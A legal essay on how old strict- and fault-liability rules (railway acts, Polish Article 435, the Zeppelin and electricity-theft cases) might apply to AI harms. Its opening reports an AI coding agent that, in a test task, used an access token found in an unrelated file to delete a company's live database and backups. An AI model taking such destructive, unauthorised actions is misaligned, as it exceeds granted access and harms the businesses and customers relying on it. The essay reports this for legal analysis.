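# Old liability rules applied to AI by analogy: natural-force enterprises, dangerous activities, things, employees and animals

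## What the old rules say and what kind of software they now meet

Civil liability is the part of private law that determines when one person must compensate another for harm. Few of its rules mention artificial intelligence (AI). *Rapport polonais* (Lerman-Balsaux, Pfeifer-Chomiczewska and Staszczyk, 2025) reports that Polish law has no liability provisions of its own for AI, and in February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have eased the burden of proof for victims across the European Union. Outside the law on defective products, courts dealing with harm caused by software therefore have to work with rules that earlier lawmakers and judges made for railways, reservoirs, factory workers and livestock.

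In April 2026 the gap became a practical problem for several car-rental firms. They ran their bookings on software from a small company, PocketOS, which used the AI coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April the AI agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Within nine seconds, the command deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept on the same storage volume. On Saturday morning renters arrived at counters where the staff had no record of them, and the firms reconstructed their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. By Sunday Railway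 had recovered the data from separate disaster backups, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

It is unclear who must compensate the rental firms for the lost Saturday. They have a contract with PocketOS, which may limit what they can claim, and presumably none with the other companies. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive pointed to a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. The agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay compensation. Most of the damage, including overtime and missed rentals, was also pure economic loss, unless a court treats the deleted records as damaged property. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and many liability rules exclude it.

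Three roles recur in accidents like this one. The developer, here Anthropic, trains the model. The deployer, here the company behind Cursor, uses the model in a service or business. The user, here PocketOS, gives it instructions. One company can hold two roles, and PocketOS was arguably also a deployer, since it ran the agent inside its own business. Railway held none of the three, although its system carried out the deletion. Other schemes distinguish more roles. For example, the questionnaire that Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues answer for Poland also names manufacturers, owners and data suppliers.

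### Fault, strict and vicarious liability

Fault liability, which common-law lawyers call negligence, applies only when the defendant was less careful than the law requires. In Poland the victim must prove that the conduct was unlawful and that it was intentional or negligent. In England the elements are a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 English legal statement, negligence decides many cases that a contract does not. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care the law requires. If the defendant took that care, the victim bears the loss. A rental firm suing over the PocketOS deletion would need to show that somebody was careless, perhaps by leaving a powerful token in a file or by designing an interface that wiped live data without asking for confirmation.

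Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Wagner (2012) explains in *Strict Liability* that the German version rests on the defendant having created or controlled a source of increased danger. It covers what Büyüksagis and van Boom (2013), in *Strict Liability in Contemporary European Codification*, call residual risk, the risk that reasonable care does not remove. Wagner also argues that a fault rule lets a railway that takes every sensible precaution decide how many trains to run without considering the accidents that still happen, because it does not pay for them. Strict liability makes the railway pay for those accidents, so it has a reason to take them into account. A victim who relies on strict liability does not need to identify a careless act, but must find a strict rule that covers the defendant.

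Vicarious liability is one person's liability for a wrong that another commits, typically an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. Article 430 of the Polish Civil Code, for example, makes a business strictly liable for people who work under its direction and must follow its instructions, so it is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. The worker, however, must have been at fault while doing the assigned task. If a careless human technician had deleted the rental bookings, a court could have applied such a rule without much trouble.

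Strict rules for industry came in because the new machines hurt people even when their operators took care. The first modern strict rule, which became the model, was a Prussian railway act of 1838, passed when the kingdom had a single 34-kilometre line between Berlin and Potsdam. According to *Risk and Strict Liability* (Brüggemeier 2012), the act made the company pay for harm to passengers, goods and outsiders unless it could prove the victim's own fault or an unavoidable external cause, and the dangerous nature of railways did not count as such a cause. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, whose written opinion shaped the clause, seems to have borrowed from the Roman rule that ship's carriers, innkeepers and stable-keepers were liable for their customers' goods even without fault. Where no such statute applied, judges stretched the idea of fault. In an 1861 case about property damaged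 by railway sparks, a Munich appeal court treated running a railway as a fault in itself.

The German Empire's liability act of 1871 extended strict liability for death and injury to railways nationwide, but heavy industry fought off the same rule for itself. Certain dangerous enterprises were liable only for the fault of their managers and representatives, and in 1884 a compulsory state insurance scheme took over accidents at work. Brüggemeier finds three arguments behind the German strict rules: whoever uses a risky technology for his own and society's benefit should answer for the harm it does, an enterprise can spread losses through insurance and prices, and it can reduce the risk through control and safety measures. German lawmakers added similar statutes for cars in 1909, for aircraft in 1922, and later for nuclear power and genetic engineering. Because each statute names its own technology,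 each new technology raises the question of whether an existing rule already covers it.

### How judges stretch a rule

A civil-law judge starts from the words of a code or statute. Broad interpretation means reading those words widely enough to cover a new case, as Prussian courts did when they brought horse-drawn vehicles under the railway act. Extension by analogy applies the rule to a case its words do not cover, because that case resembles the covered ones in the respect that justifies the rule. The *Spanish Civil Code* (Ministerio de Justicia translation, 2016) provides for both. Under Article 3, judges must read provisions by their wording, context and history and by the social reality of the time, with attention above all to their purpose. Article 4 allows analogy where the law regulates a similar case and the judge perceives "identical reason" in both. It forbids extending criminal,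 temporary and exceptional laws beyond the cases they name.

That last restriction strongly affects strict liability. In some systems fault is the general rule and strict liability the exception. In Poland, for example, liability for risk applies only under conditions that a statute lays down. A judge in such a system may read the words of a strict rule generously but has little freedom to go beyond them. It therefore matters a good deal whether a court calls its reasoning interpretation or analogy, even where the practical result would be the same.

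German and Austrian courts disagree on whether strict liability rules extend by analogy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused in 1971 to apply the strict rules for gas and electricity installations to water pipes, and left any new category to the legislature. Austria's Supreme Court held in 1973, in a case about fireworks, that the strict rules scattered through its statutes extend in principle by analogy to all dangerous businesses. The Austrian test considers how often harm occurs and how grave it can be. According to Büyüksagis and van Boom, a chairlift, an ammunition plant and a high-tension cable met it, but a bulldozer and a construction business did not. Koch (2017), in *Austria*, still describes the Austrian practice as cautious. In some fields, German courts have raised the duty to keep others safe so high that a defendant can hardly ever show enough care, so the defendant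 still bears the loss through fault liability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a common-law judge must follow or distinguish an earlier decision when the new facts match the old ones in the relevant respects. Distinguishing means pointing to a difference that justifies a narrower ruling while leaving the earlier result intact. If the new facts lie outside the earlier ruling, the judge may extend it by analogy but does not have to. An analogy is one reason among others and is stronger when the cases are more alike. A court may reject it if it no longer finds the old decision's reasoning persuasive.

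It is often unclear how widely an old ruling applies. In one case, somebody fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. That ruling could be read as covering only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure if its maker is careless. The widest reading includes ladders and lawnmowers, and a lawyer with an injured client might try to extend it to a program.

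In both traditions, an analogy is good when the new case shares the feature that justified the old rule. Resemblance alone is not enough, because any two things are alike in some way. A knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. A chairlift looks nothing like a firework, but the Austrian court considered both to carry a danger above the acceptable level.

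Applying the test to software means finding the reason or reasons for the old rule and then checking whether each one holds for the software. A company that sells a coding agent can buy insurance and raise its prices, much as a railway could, but its product does not run on steam pressure and cannot run anyone over. The railway rule therefore seems transferable if its purpose is to spread losses, and not at all transferable if its purpose is to address physical force. But nearly any business can insure itself, including a bakery, so loss spreading alone gives no reason to treat software differently from everything else.

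### Learned and general-purpose systems

A conventional program does what a programmer wrote. If a hotel's booking software refuses reservations after midnight, somebody wrote that instruction, and somebody else can find the line and change it. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The developer takes a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values and runs an automatic procedure that alters the values until the outputs fit a set of examples well enough. No line in the resulting software states the rule it follows. The EU's AI Act draws on the same contrast when it defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

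A general-purpose system is a learned system that can do many tasks, most of which its maker never specified. The usual example is a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues point out that the makers of these models do not build them for any particular context of use. An AI agent is a general-purpose system that takes actions in other systems to reach a goal. The agent at PocketOS, which deleted renters' bookings, was one of these, and the model inside it could just as easily have drafted a letter to the renters.

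Seven features of these systems matter for the old rules.

1. Behaviour learned and not written: a spam filter blocks messages with a certain turn of phrase because users marked thousands of similar messages as junk, though no programmer ever listed the phrase.
2. No fixed purpose: the same model helps one person with a wedding speech and the next with a tax form.
3. Change after release: a company updates the model behind its help desk overnight, and on Tuesday a customer gets a different answer to the question she asked on Monday.
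4. Identical copies in wide use: a thousand clinics use one model to read X-rays, and if it overlooks a certain kind of fracture, it does so in all of them.
5. Harm done through information: a chatbot gives a traveller the wrong deadline for a refund, and the traveller misses the real one.
6. Control split among developer, deployer and user: one company trains a model, another builds it into an accounting program, and a bookkeeper types the request that produces a wrong payment.
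7. No legal personality or assets: a customer can sue a shop or its cashier, but the shop's chatbot is neither a human being nor a company in law, and it has no money with which to pay.

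## Electricity and airships: two earlier tests of legal analogy

Around 1900, judges had to decide whether statutes written for older things covered the public electricity supply and the airship, which those statutes did not mention.

### Electric current as a thing

The German Criminal Code punished anyone who stole another person's movable "thing" (*Sache*). In the late 1890s, the Reichsgericht, the highest court of the German Empire, heard cases about people who had drawn electric current without paying. In two rulings, the second in 1899, it refused to treat this as theft because it did not regard electricity as a thing.

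On the usual reading at the time, a thing was a physical body that takes up space, whether solid, liquid or gaseous. Burning a neighbour's lighting gas was therefore theft, but using the neighbour's steam or water power was not, because a force is not a body. This made the court's question one of physics, and some lawyers of the period thought that natural scientists should answer it first. The answer could also change with the science, and some modern scholars argue that current is matter too, so an ordinary theft conviction would have been possible all along.

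The legislature reacted quickly. The parliamentary index in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Elektrizität* (2025) records a bill's first reading on 27 February 1900 and its third on 23 March. The *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900) followed on 9 April and made it a crime to draw someone else's electrical energy through a conductor not meant for the regular supply, with the intention of unlawfully keeping it. Until then, the state could not punish the takers as thieves. The power companies bore the loss unless they could find the taker and recover the money in a civil claim, which the criminal rulings did not rule out.

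The new law closed the gap within about a year of the second ruling, but it covered only people who took electricity through a conductor not meant for that purpose. It did not cover someone who plugged a lamp into a stranger's ordinary wall socket, because the socket is meant for drawing electricity. In a resolution on the 1908 budget, the Reichstag asked for a bill that would protect electrical energy more effectively.

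Dutch judges applied the existing theft provision to electricity without a new statute. A consumer had switched off the electricity meter at times to use power for free. The provision uses the word *goed* (a good), which lawyers had understood mainly as a movable object. On 23 May 1921 the Supreme Court held that the consumer had taken a good from the electricity company, because people can control electricity. It did not matter whether current takes up space. In 1982 the court took the same approach to money in a bank account and held that a person can embezzle it.

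The German word did not make the German answer inevitable either. Neue Justiz (1971), an East German law journal, printed a decision about a man who had broken the seal on his electricity meter and bypassed it, taking current worth 1,562.64 marks over two years. His lawyer argued that energy was not a *Sache* (thing). The appeal court overturned the judgment against him but rejected that argument, reasoning from the purpose of the chapter on socialist property.

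Dutch courts later applied this reasoning to objects that exist only in a computer game. Two youths beat a 13-year-old boy and threatened him with a knife until he gave up an amulet and a mask in the online game RuneScape. According to TechnoLlama's blog post *All your loot are belong to us*, a court in Leeuwarden convicted the attackers in 2009 and imposed 160 hours of community service. The post also traces the idea that non-material goods can be stolen back to the 1921 ruling. AP's *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012) reported that the defence lawyer called the items neither tangible nor material and contrasted them with electricity. On 31 January 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction, with 144 hours of community service.

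The article *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* points out two oddities in this. The first is that RuneScape's rules do not allow players to steal, and its design is meant to make unlawful transfers impossible. The second is that the game's producer owns the objects and loses nothing when they move from one player to another. On the first, a law professor writing on the blog Madisonian replied that this theft had happened entirely outside the game's rules, and he approved of the court recognising the items' economic and status value. The point about ownership is harder to answer, but the boy did lose the use of something he valued, whoever owned it.

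The rental firms in the PocketOS case were in a similar position. Their bookings were stored on another company's disks, and they lost the use of those records for a weekend. A court that defines property by what people can control would find it fairly easy to include the records, while one that requires property to take up space would have to look for damage to the disk.

All of these were criminal cases, which limits what they can settle about compensation. A criminal court may interpret an offence but may not extend it by analogy against the accused, because people should be able to know in advance what the law punishes. The Reichsgericht therefore had to decide whether current was a thing, and could not convict on the ground that it closely resembled one. The Dutch court had to present its decision as an interpretation of the word "good", although a critic could fairly call it an analogy.

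A civil judge deciding who pays for an accident does not face that ban. So the German refusal is weak evidence that a civil court must refuse, and the Dutch rulings do not oblige a civil court to treat a virtual mask or a program as a thing. German civil lawyers have mostly followed the Reichsgericht anyway and do not count electricity as a thing under the Civil Code. Lawmakers can avoid the dispute by naming electricity, as Poland's list of natural forces and the EU's definition of a product do.

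### The Zeppelin at Echterdingen

The airship case was a civil claim by an onlooker injured by the anchor chain of Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin's airship. On 5 August 1908 Zeppelin had to land at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart, because of a leak. The Spectator (1908) reported that he was waiting for fresh hydrogen when a thunderstorm tore the airship from its moorings. It exploded and burned, and several soldiers who had been holding it down were seriously injured.

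The nearest strict rule for airships was the railway provision of the 1871 liability act, which made the company liable unless it proved an act of God or the victim's own fault. According to Schefer (2017), in *Die Gefährdungshaftung im Sport*, German courts had long applied an earlier railway rule, the Prussian provision of 1838, to steamships, electric express railways and cars. On 11 January 1912 the Reichsgericht declined to extend the railway rule to airships. It held that strict liability was an exception and did not carry over to the peculiar conditions of airship travel. Because the legislature had not covered airships, the danger they posed did not affect the decision.

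That left fault liability. According to the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law — Strict Liability Act*, an index of German decisions, the defendant had a duty to take particular care, but the court found no negligence in the decision to fly, the preparations, the anchoring or the cordon. It classed the storm as an act of God, and the spectator had to bear the loss.

The finding about the storm also shows a limit of analogy. The 1871 act excused railways for acts of God, so the spectator might well have lost even if the court had extended the act to airships. A court that applies an old rule by analogy normally applies its defences too, and lawmakers chose those defences with the old technology in mind.

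The German legislature passed an air traffic act in 1922, ten years after the ruling and fourteen after the accident. Under section 19, which Brüggemeier quotes, the operator must pay when an accident in operating an aircraft kills or injures a person or damages property. The act capped the amounts and made insurance compulsory, but made no exception for acts of God. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in BGH (2016), called this the strictest form of strict liability in German law. Under the act, the spectator would have recovered damages, at least up to the cap. Before 1922, bystanders on the ground bore the cost of any accident that happened despite the operator's care.

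Cars were covered by legislation sooner. Brüggemeier reports that the first official German count, in 1907, found 10,000 cars and 15,000 motorcycles, and strict liability for them came in 1909. The timing of these laws may have depended partly on who was losing money. Illegal connections repeatedly cost the power companies money, and they got a statute in about a year. The airship ruling left an individual bystander without compensation, and a world war came between the ruling and the act. These cases fit the explanation that organised victims get laws faster, but two or three cases are too few to show it.

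### The German list and the Austrian analogies

Schefer traces the present German position, known as the principle of enumeration, back to the Zeppelin case. Under this principle, strict liability covers only the cases that a statute lists. This fits how German lawmakers have worked. The drafters of the Civil Code did not want to fill it with special rules, so they included only one strict liability rule, for animals, and left the rest to separate acts. Wagner describes the courts' restraint in extending strict liability as respect for a political prerogative.

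The Federal Court of Justice confirmed the principle in BGH (1971), after a municipal water main burst and flooded a timber importer's premises. The court rejected the analogy with gas and electricity lines and refused to recognise a general strict liability for public authorities. The importer could rely only on a Civil Code provision about collapsing structures, under which an owner can avoid liability by proving proper care.

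Six years later the governing parties' bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (1977), proposed extending the rule for electricity and gas lines to other pipelines, and the change became law. The legislature adopted the solution that the court had declined to introduce by itself, but anyone flooded in the meantime could rely only on the weaker provision.

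Schefer collects the objections to this system. Hein Kötz, a German comparative lawyer, could not see why strict liability covers road and rail traffic but not shipping. Other scholars have asked courts to extend the statutes to ski tows and motorboats, or asked the legislature for broadly worded rules that judges could extend. The prevailing answer is that the legislature did not intend strict liability to extend beyond the cases it enacted. Firms can therefore easily predict whether strict liability applies to them, but the gaps depend more on the order in which lawmakers took up each technology than on how dangerous it is.

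Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH), fills such gaps by analogy. Its much-repeated formula, found in OGH (1979), defines a dangerous business as one whose operator may do things that the law would forbid if only the people at risk mattered. These include releasing enormous elemental forces, moving heavy masses at great speed, making or using explosives, undermining solid ground and making the airspace unsafe. An airship of 1908 fits the last item almost exactly.

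In practice the formula excludes a good deal. The 1979 ruling left out ski tows, on which lower courts had disagreed. In one case that the OGH later reviewed, the trial court treated a ski tow as a dangerous business and awarded damages, but the appeal court reversed the award because nobody had proved fault. According to the OGH's case notes, a water-jump facility is not covered either. Schefer concludes that the court has refused the analogy in most cases, and the OGH (1971) had already warned against stretching the concept too far.

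Later rulings made the test more precise. Under OGH (1995), an industrial business is not dangerous simply because it is industrial. Harm must be more probable than usual, and there must also be a risk of exceptionally great damage, even if the damage that actually happened was of another kind. OGH (2017) adds that the danger must be present regularly and generally in that type of business, and not arise only from special circumstances. The OGH therefore refused strict liability for a ghost train with a construction fault, since the fault did not turn a harmless amusement into a dangerous one. OGH (1992) rules out analogy where a statute already specifically regulates the operator's liability.

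A court that accepts the analogy must still decide which statute to extend, because the Austrian statutes differ in their caps, time limits and defences. If an Austrian court had heard the spectator's claim under today's statutes, the storm could have excused the operator by analogy with one act but not under the aviation act. The Austrian scholar Helmut Koziol criticises the courts for largely failing to explain how to choose between statutes. He would extend a statute only to dangers of the kind it addresses, but he still prefers such analogies to leaving the gaps open.

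A claim against the companies behind PocketOS's agent for strict liability by analogy would fail in Germany, where no statute lists AI agents. An Austrian court would at least consider whether the agent was dangerous, but the claim would have poor prospects. Deleting a database releases no elemental force, and this deletion depended on special circumstances, since a token with full permissions was in an unrelated file. The ghost-train ruling also supports the defence. The claimant's better argument would be that an agent with access to live systems is dangerous in regular use, because nobody can list in advance what it will do there. The court would then need evidence of how often such agents cause harm and how bad the worst case is.

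If that argument succeeded, the Austrian rules of proof would help the claimant considerably. The OGH said in 1973 that the operator of a dangerous business must prove any defence, such as an act of God or the victim's own fault, and also bears any unresolvable uncertainty about causation or the course of the accident. Accidents involving a learned system often leave much uncertainty of this kind, because no line of code shows why the system issued a particular command.

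## Poland: enterprises powered by natural forces

The Polish rule falls between the German list and the Austrian analogies. Article 435 of the Civil Code of 1964 covers every enterprise "set in motion by natural forces", such as steam, gas, electricity or liquid fuels, without naming specific technologies like railways or gas mains. Whoever runs such an enterprise on his own account must pay for the harm its operation causes to people or property, however careful he was. The second paragraph extends the rule to businesses that make or use explosives.

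Because the list of forces is open, a Polish judge can include a new source of power under the existing wording, without an analogy. However, a force of nature must drive the business. A factory full of robots easily meets that condition, but Polish lawyers disagree about whether a company that sells only the output of a language model does.

### From the railway act to Article 435

The standard textbook example of the rule is a traveller who slips on an icy station platform. *Odpowiedzialność deliktowa za stwarzanie szczególnego niebezpieczeństwa dla otoczenia w XXI wieku* (Moska, 2025), a study of strict liability for special dangers, traces the example back at least to court rulings under an Austrian act of 1869. That act made railway companies strictly liable for harm that arose in the movement of the enterprise. Article 152 of the Polish Code of Obligations of 1933 imposed the same kind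 of liability on all enterprises set in motion by natural forces, and the 1964 code kept this wording. Under the 1933 code the owner was liable unless somebody else ran the enterprise on his own account. Since 1964 only the person who runs it is liable.

In the 1968 article *Zakres odpowiedzialności na zasadzie ryzyka prowadzącego na własny rachunek przedsiębiorstwo*, Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska describes the operator as the person who decides the purpose, form and manner of the enterprise's work, does so in his own name, and bears its profits and losses at the moment of the accident. A tenant can qualify, but a manager who acts for someone else cannot. The operator must also be a person in law. If an AI agent ran a factory from day to day, the operator would therefore be the company that bore the factory's profits and losses, not the agent.

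The victim has to show that the defendant runs such an enterprise and that the harm occurred in connection with its movement. The operator can then avoid liability only by proving that force majeure caused the harm, that the victim alone was to blame, or that a third party for whom the operator is not responsible was solely to blame. A victim whose carelessness contributed to the harm keeps the claim but may receive less money under another article of the code. If a third party's carelessness and the enterprise's movement together caused the harm, the third party and the operator each owe the victim the whole sum and settle their shares afterwards.

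Polish law normally requires a claimant to prove that the harm was a normal consequence of its cause. Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska argues that Article 435 relieves the victim of this burden. The article introduces its defences with the word "unless", which the code also uses where a defendant has to rebut a presumption. An operator who cannot prove a defence is therefore liable even if nobody can find out why the accident happened. In her view, strict liability was partly meant for such accidents. The argument would help victims of learned systems as much as the Austrian rules of proof do, provided that the defendant's business falls under the article.

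### Which enterprises count

Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska describes natural forces as energy sources other than people and animals. People direct these forces but have not fully mastered them, so the forces may react in unforeseeable ways and are quite likely to do harm. In her view, an enterprise is powered by natural forces if it could not achieve its economic purpose without them. The number of machines does not decide this, so a power station with a single motor may qualify, while a large farm with dozens of tractors does not. In 1968 a textile mill could not achieve its purpose without natural forces, but a farm or a Polish building firm still could. The answer can therefore change as an industry mechanises.

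She also considered nuclear reactors, which the drafters had apparently overlooked. Another scholar, Warkałło, had argued that Article 435 could not apply to them because a reactor produces energy and nothing drives it. She replied that "set in motion" should not be read so literally. The rule exists mainly because of the danger, she argued, so there is even more reason to hold a business liable for releasing such forces than for merely using them. Poland now has separate rules for nuclear damage, but her argument is an early example of lawyers interpreting the article by its purpose when its wording did not quite fit.

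On its own, the test of dependence now covers far too much. Moska points out that almost no business today can function without processed natural forces, and a dentist or an accountant would have to close during a long power cut. The Supreme Court had narrowed the test on 12 July 1977, in case IV CR 216/77, by naming three factors, which were how much danger the equipment creates, how complicated the conversion of elementary energy into work is, and the general level of technology. On this basis a cinema did not qualify, although it needs electricity to show films. Rulings of 2008 and 2018 also require that the enterprise use the forces directly, in machines that turn energy into work or into other forms of energy, and that the enterprise as a whole depend on this to function.

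The courts agree that energy companies, gasworks, power stations and airports are enterprises powered by natural forces, and lower courts have added amusement parks. According to the civil lawyer Zelek, a water reservoir on its own does not qualify, because it holds back an elemental force without processing it. This outcome is strange, since a burst dam can do far more damage than a merry-go-round.

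Some appeal courts have tried to make the danger factor more exact by looking for "large elementary powers", which in practice means how much energy the equipment uses. Moska objects that nobody knows how many watts count as large, or whether a court should add up the power of all the machines or count only the most powerful one. Moska also argues that some appliances use a lot of energy and are fairly safe, while some dangerous activities use little, and that the danger need not come from electricity at all.

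### How far "movement" reaches

Once an enterprise qualifies, its operator is strictly liable for more than accidents with machines. The word *ruch* (movement) could refer only to the machines that natural forces drive, or to everything the enterprise does. A few Polish scholars took the narrow view under the 1933 code, and drafts of the new code from 1954 and 1960 would have adopted it by requiring that the movement of powered equipment cause the harm. The final text dropped that requirement, and Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska thinks the drafters did so deliberately to adopt the wide view.

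Courts and commentators have since applied the article to a visitor injured by a falling beam while the factory's machines were idle, a passenger who fell while boarding a stationary tram, and a worker who fell off a ramp while counting sacks of sugar. A traveller who slips on an icy platform can claim from the railway even if no train is in the station. Moska's most extreme example is a 2010 Supreme Court order about an employee who had a stroke after a conversation with a superior upset him.

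Article 435 can apply even when the accident happens away from the enterprise's premises. In 1952 the Supreme Court dealt with a blasting cap that had ended up in a load of coal and exploded in a customer's stove. The stove was a long way from the mine, but Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska writes that the accident originated in the mine's work. By the same reasoning, distance would not prevent Article 435 from applying to a software company whose AI causes harm in a customer's office hundreds of kilometres away.

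Moska finds the wide reading extremely unjust. The railway uses much more energy than the cinema, but a person is no more likely to slip on its platform than in the cinema's car park. A cleaner at a power station is no more likely, and perhaps less likely, to have a stroke after talking to the boss than a lawyer at a big firm. In her view, a danger in one part of a business does not justify strict liability in another part that is no more dangerous than the street outside.

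### A survey of what people find fair

Moska tested this view in an online survey of 320 people, probably the first of its kind in Polish legal literature. The respondents lived in Wielkopolska, the region around Poznań, were aged 20 to 60 and had at least a secondary education. She used quotas to match the sample to this population of about 1.2 million by sex, age and education. Each person read five short cases and said who should pay, using only their own sense of fairness rather than any knowledge of the law.

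In the first case, a passenger breaks a leg on an icy platform although railway staff had spread salt and a de-icing product. In the second, the same thing happens to a customer in a cinema's car park. In the third, the earth dam of a power station's reservoir bursts despite regular inspections, and the flood damages a man's house beyond repair. In the fourth, the arm of an amusement park carousel breaks for unknown reasons, and a girl is left disabled for life. In the fifth, a girl at the same kind of park slips on the wet floor of the ticket office, despite warning signs, and breaks a leg.

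Respondents could answer that the business should pay despite its care, that it should pay only if it had been careless, that nobody should pay, or that none of these answers matched their opinion. The first answer corresponds to strict liability and the second to fault liability.

| Case | Strict liability | Fault liability | Nobody pays | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy railway platform | 28.4% | 53.8% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
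| Icy cinema car park | 28.1% | 53.8% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| Burst reservoir | 65.9% | 20.9% | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Broken carousel | 61.3% | 21.3% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Wet ticket-office floor | 20.6% | 47.2% | 25.9% | 6.3% |

Under the prevailing reading of Article 435, the railway is strictly liable and the cinema is not, but respondents judged the two almost identically. They also judged the two amusement-park accidents very differently, although the law treats them alike. Moska concludes that people care about how dangerous the event was rather than the type of business. Answers were similar across sexes and age groups. People with only a secondary education favoured fault liability more often in the first two cases, but this did not change the pattern.

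The survey has limits, some of which Moska acknowledges. It used quota sampling, which is weaker than random sampling, and covered one region, which does not represent the whole country. The cases also differ in the severity of the harm as well as the danger of the event. The reservoir victim loses a home and the carousel victim is disabled for life, while all three slips end in a broken leg, so respondents may have been reacting to how badly the victim suffered. Moska suggests that the size of the damage may explain why the reservoir drew slightly more support for strict liability than the carousel. The comparison between the platform and the car park is cleaner because only the type of business changes, and it is the strongest evidence against the wide reading.

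Moska uses the results to interpret the article. Polish dictionaries give eleven meanings of *ruch*, nine of which would be absurd here, leaving mechanical motion and the activity of an organisation. She starts from the second and would limit it to those activities of the enterprise that create a special danger. German law reaches a similar result, because its strict-liability statutes apply only when the harm comes from the particular danger the legislature passed them to address. She would prefer a new text that drops natural forces and makes people liable for especially dangerous activities, as Italy and several other countries do. Courts would weigh the size of the possible damage together with its probability, so an airline would still be covered because its accidents are rare but disastrous.

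None of the five cases involves software. But if Moska is right, respondents would care a good deal about what an AI system was doing when it caused harm, and little about whether it belonged to a railway or a start-up.

### Robots and self-driving cars

The rule on enterprises powered by natural forces is fairly easy to apply to machines that contain software. Kaniewski and Kowacz (2024), in *Odpowiedzialność cywilna za szkody spowodowane funkcjonowaniem sztucznej inteligencji*, report that the Polish author A. Michalak, who wrote a 2021 book on liability for software, considers it legally irrelevant that a robot runs on software. In Michalak's view, electricity moves the robot, the robot turns the energy into work, and the factory is still an enterprise set in motion by natural forces, as it was when people operated the levers.

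The same reasoning applies to vehicles under Article 436, which makes the holder of a motor vehicle strictly liable on the model of Article 435, with the same defences. A self-driving car has an engine, can move and is meant for transport, so Kaniewski and Kowacz have no doubt that it qualifies as a motor vehicle. Most scholars exclude drones because they do not regard them as a means of transport.

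The holder of the car is liable. Kaniewski and Kowacz find this quite wrong for a fully autonomous car whose "driver" is only a passenger, because they see no causal connection between such a person's inaction and the accident. This objection seems weak. Article 436 ties liability to the movement of the vehicle and not to anybody's driving, so the holder of an ordinary car is liable even for an accident that perfect driving could not have prevented. Their better argument is that the rule rests partly on human drivers' limited perception and frequent crashes. If automated cars turn out to be much safer, this reason for strict liability becomes weaker, although a heavy object moving at speed can still do serious damage.

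In theory the holder could avoid liability by proving that the software maker was solely to blame, but Kaniewski and Kowacz put the chances of this close to zero, especially for someone without technical knowledge. This does not harm the victim, because compulsory motor insurance pays up to the limits of the holder's or driver's liability. But the cost of faulty driving software initially falls on car holders and their insurers, who must then try to recover it from the manufacturer.

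### Can software be a natural force?

Michalak reaches a different result for businesses that are driven by software or exist only online, such as a virtual power plant, which uses software to coordinate electricity from many separate sources. On the traditional reading, such a business does not qualify because natural forces drive it only indirectly. Michalak cites the Supreme Court's detailed reasoning in its judgment of 21 September 2017.

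He then tentatively suggests a way around this. If "natural force" is a legal concept rather than one from physics, a court could hold that software is the natural force that sets a modern enterprise in motion. Only businesses whose software creates a high risk of harm would be liable, which would exclude an ordinary online shop that keeps its customer records in a database.

Kaniewski and Kowacz, who advise technology companies, agree and go further. They think strict liability will inevitably cover some uses of AI, through a new reading of the article, by analogy or through legislation. They rely on a commentary's view that the class of enterprises changes with the economy and technology, so a business that older rulings left out may qualify today. In their view, whether a use of AI is risky enough should depend on how autonomous the system is and how severe the harm could be, including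 financial and psychological harm. They would welcome a statute to mark the boundary. They also deny that there can be a gap in liability for AI, because civil law aims to be complete and judges fill its gaps by analogy.

In *Perspektywy rozwoju odpowiedzialności cywilnej za inteligentne roboty* (2019), Bosek, a professor who was then a Supreme Court judge, cites Article 435 and its German counterparts as rules that courts have successfully adapted to a changing economy. For intelligent robots, however, he relies mainly on the law on defective products.

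There is a reasonable case for the analogy. Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska defines a natural force as an energy source that people direct but have not fully mastered, that may react unforeseeably and that is likely to do harm. A learned system fits the criteria of incomplete mastery and unforeseeable reactions rather well, because its developer cannot predict everything it will do. Whether it is likely to do harm depends on the system and its use. But software is not an energy source. Calling it a natural force removes the only element that separates Article 435 from a general rule on dangerous activities, and the Polish legislature has not enacted such a rule.

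By contrast, Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues infer from the existing rulings on Article 435 that neither the provider that develops an AI system nor the deployer that uses it would count as running an enterprise set in motion by natural forces. This is a prediction, because they knew of no Polish ruling on liability for AI when they wrote. It is probably right for a company whose only activity is AI, but it cannot be right for every deployer, because a railway or a steelworks remains under Article 435 when it installs an AI system.

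They raise the possibility of extending the article by statute, but they think any advance choice of one responsible operator would be arbitrary when developers, deployers and several connected systems have all contributed to the result. In a resolution of December 2020, the Council of Ministers recommended fault liability for producers of AI and strict liability for those who operate it, but the legislature did not follow the recommendation.

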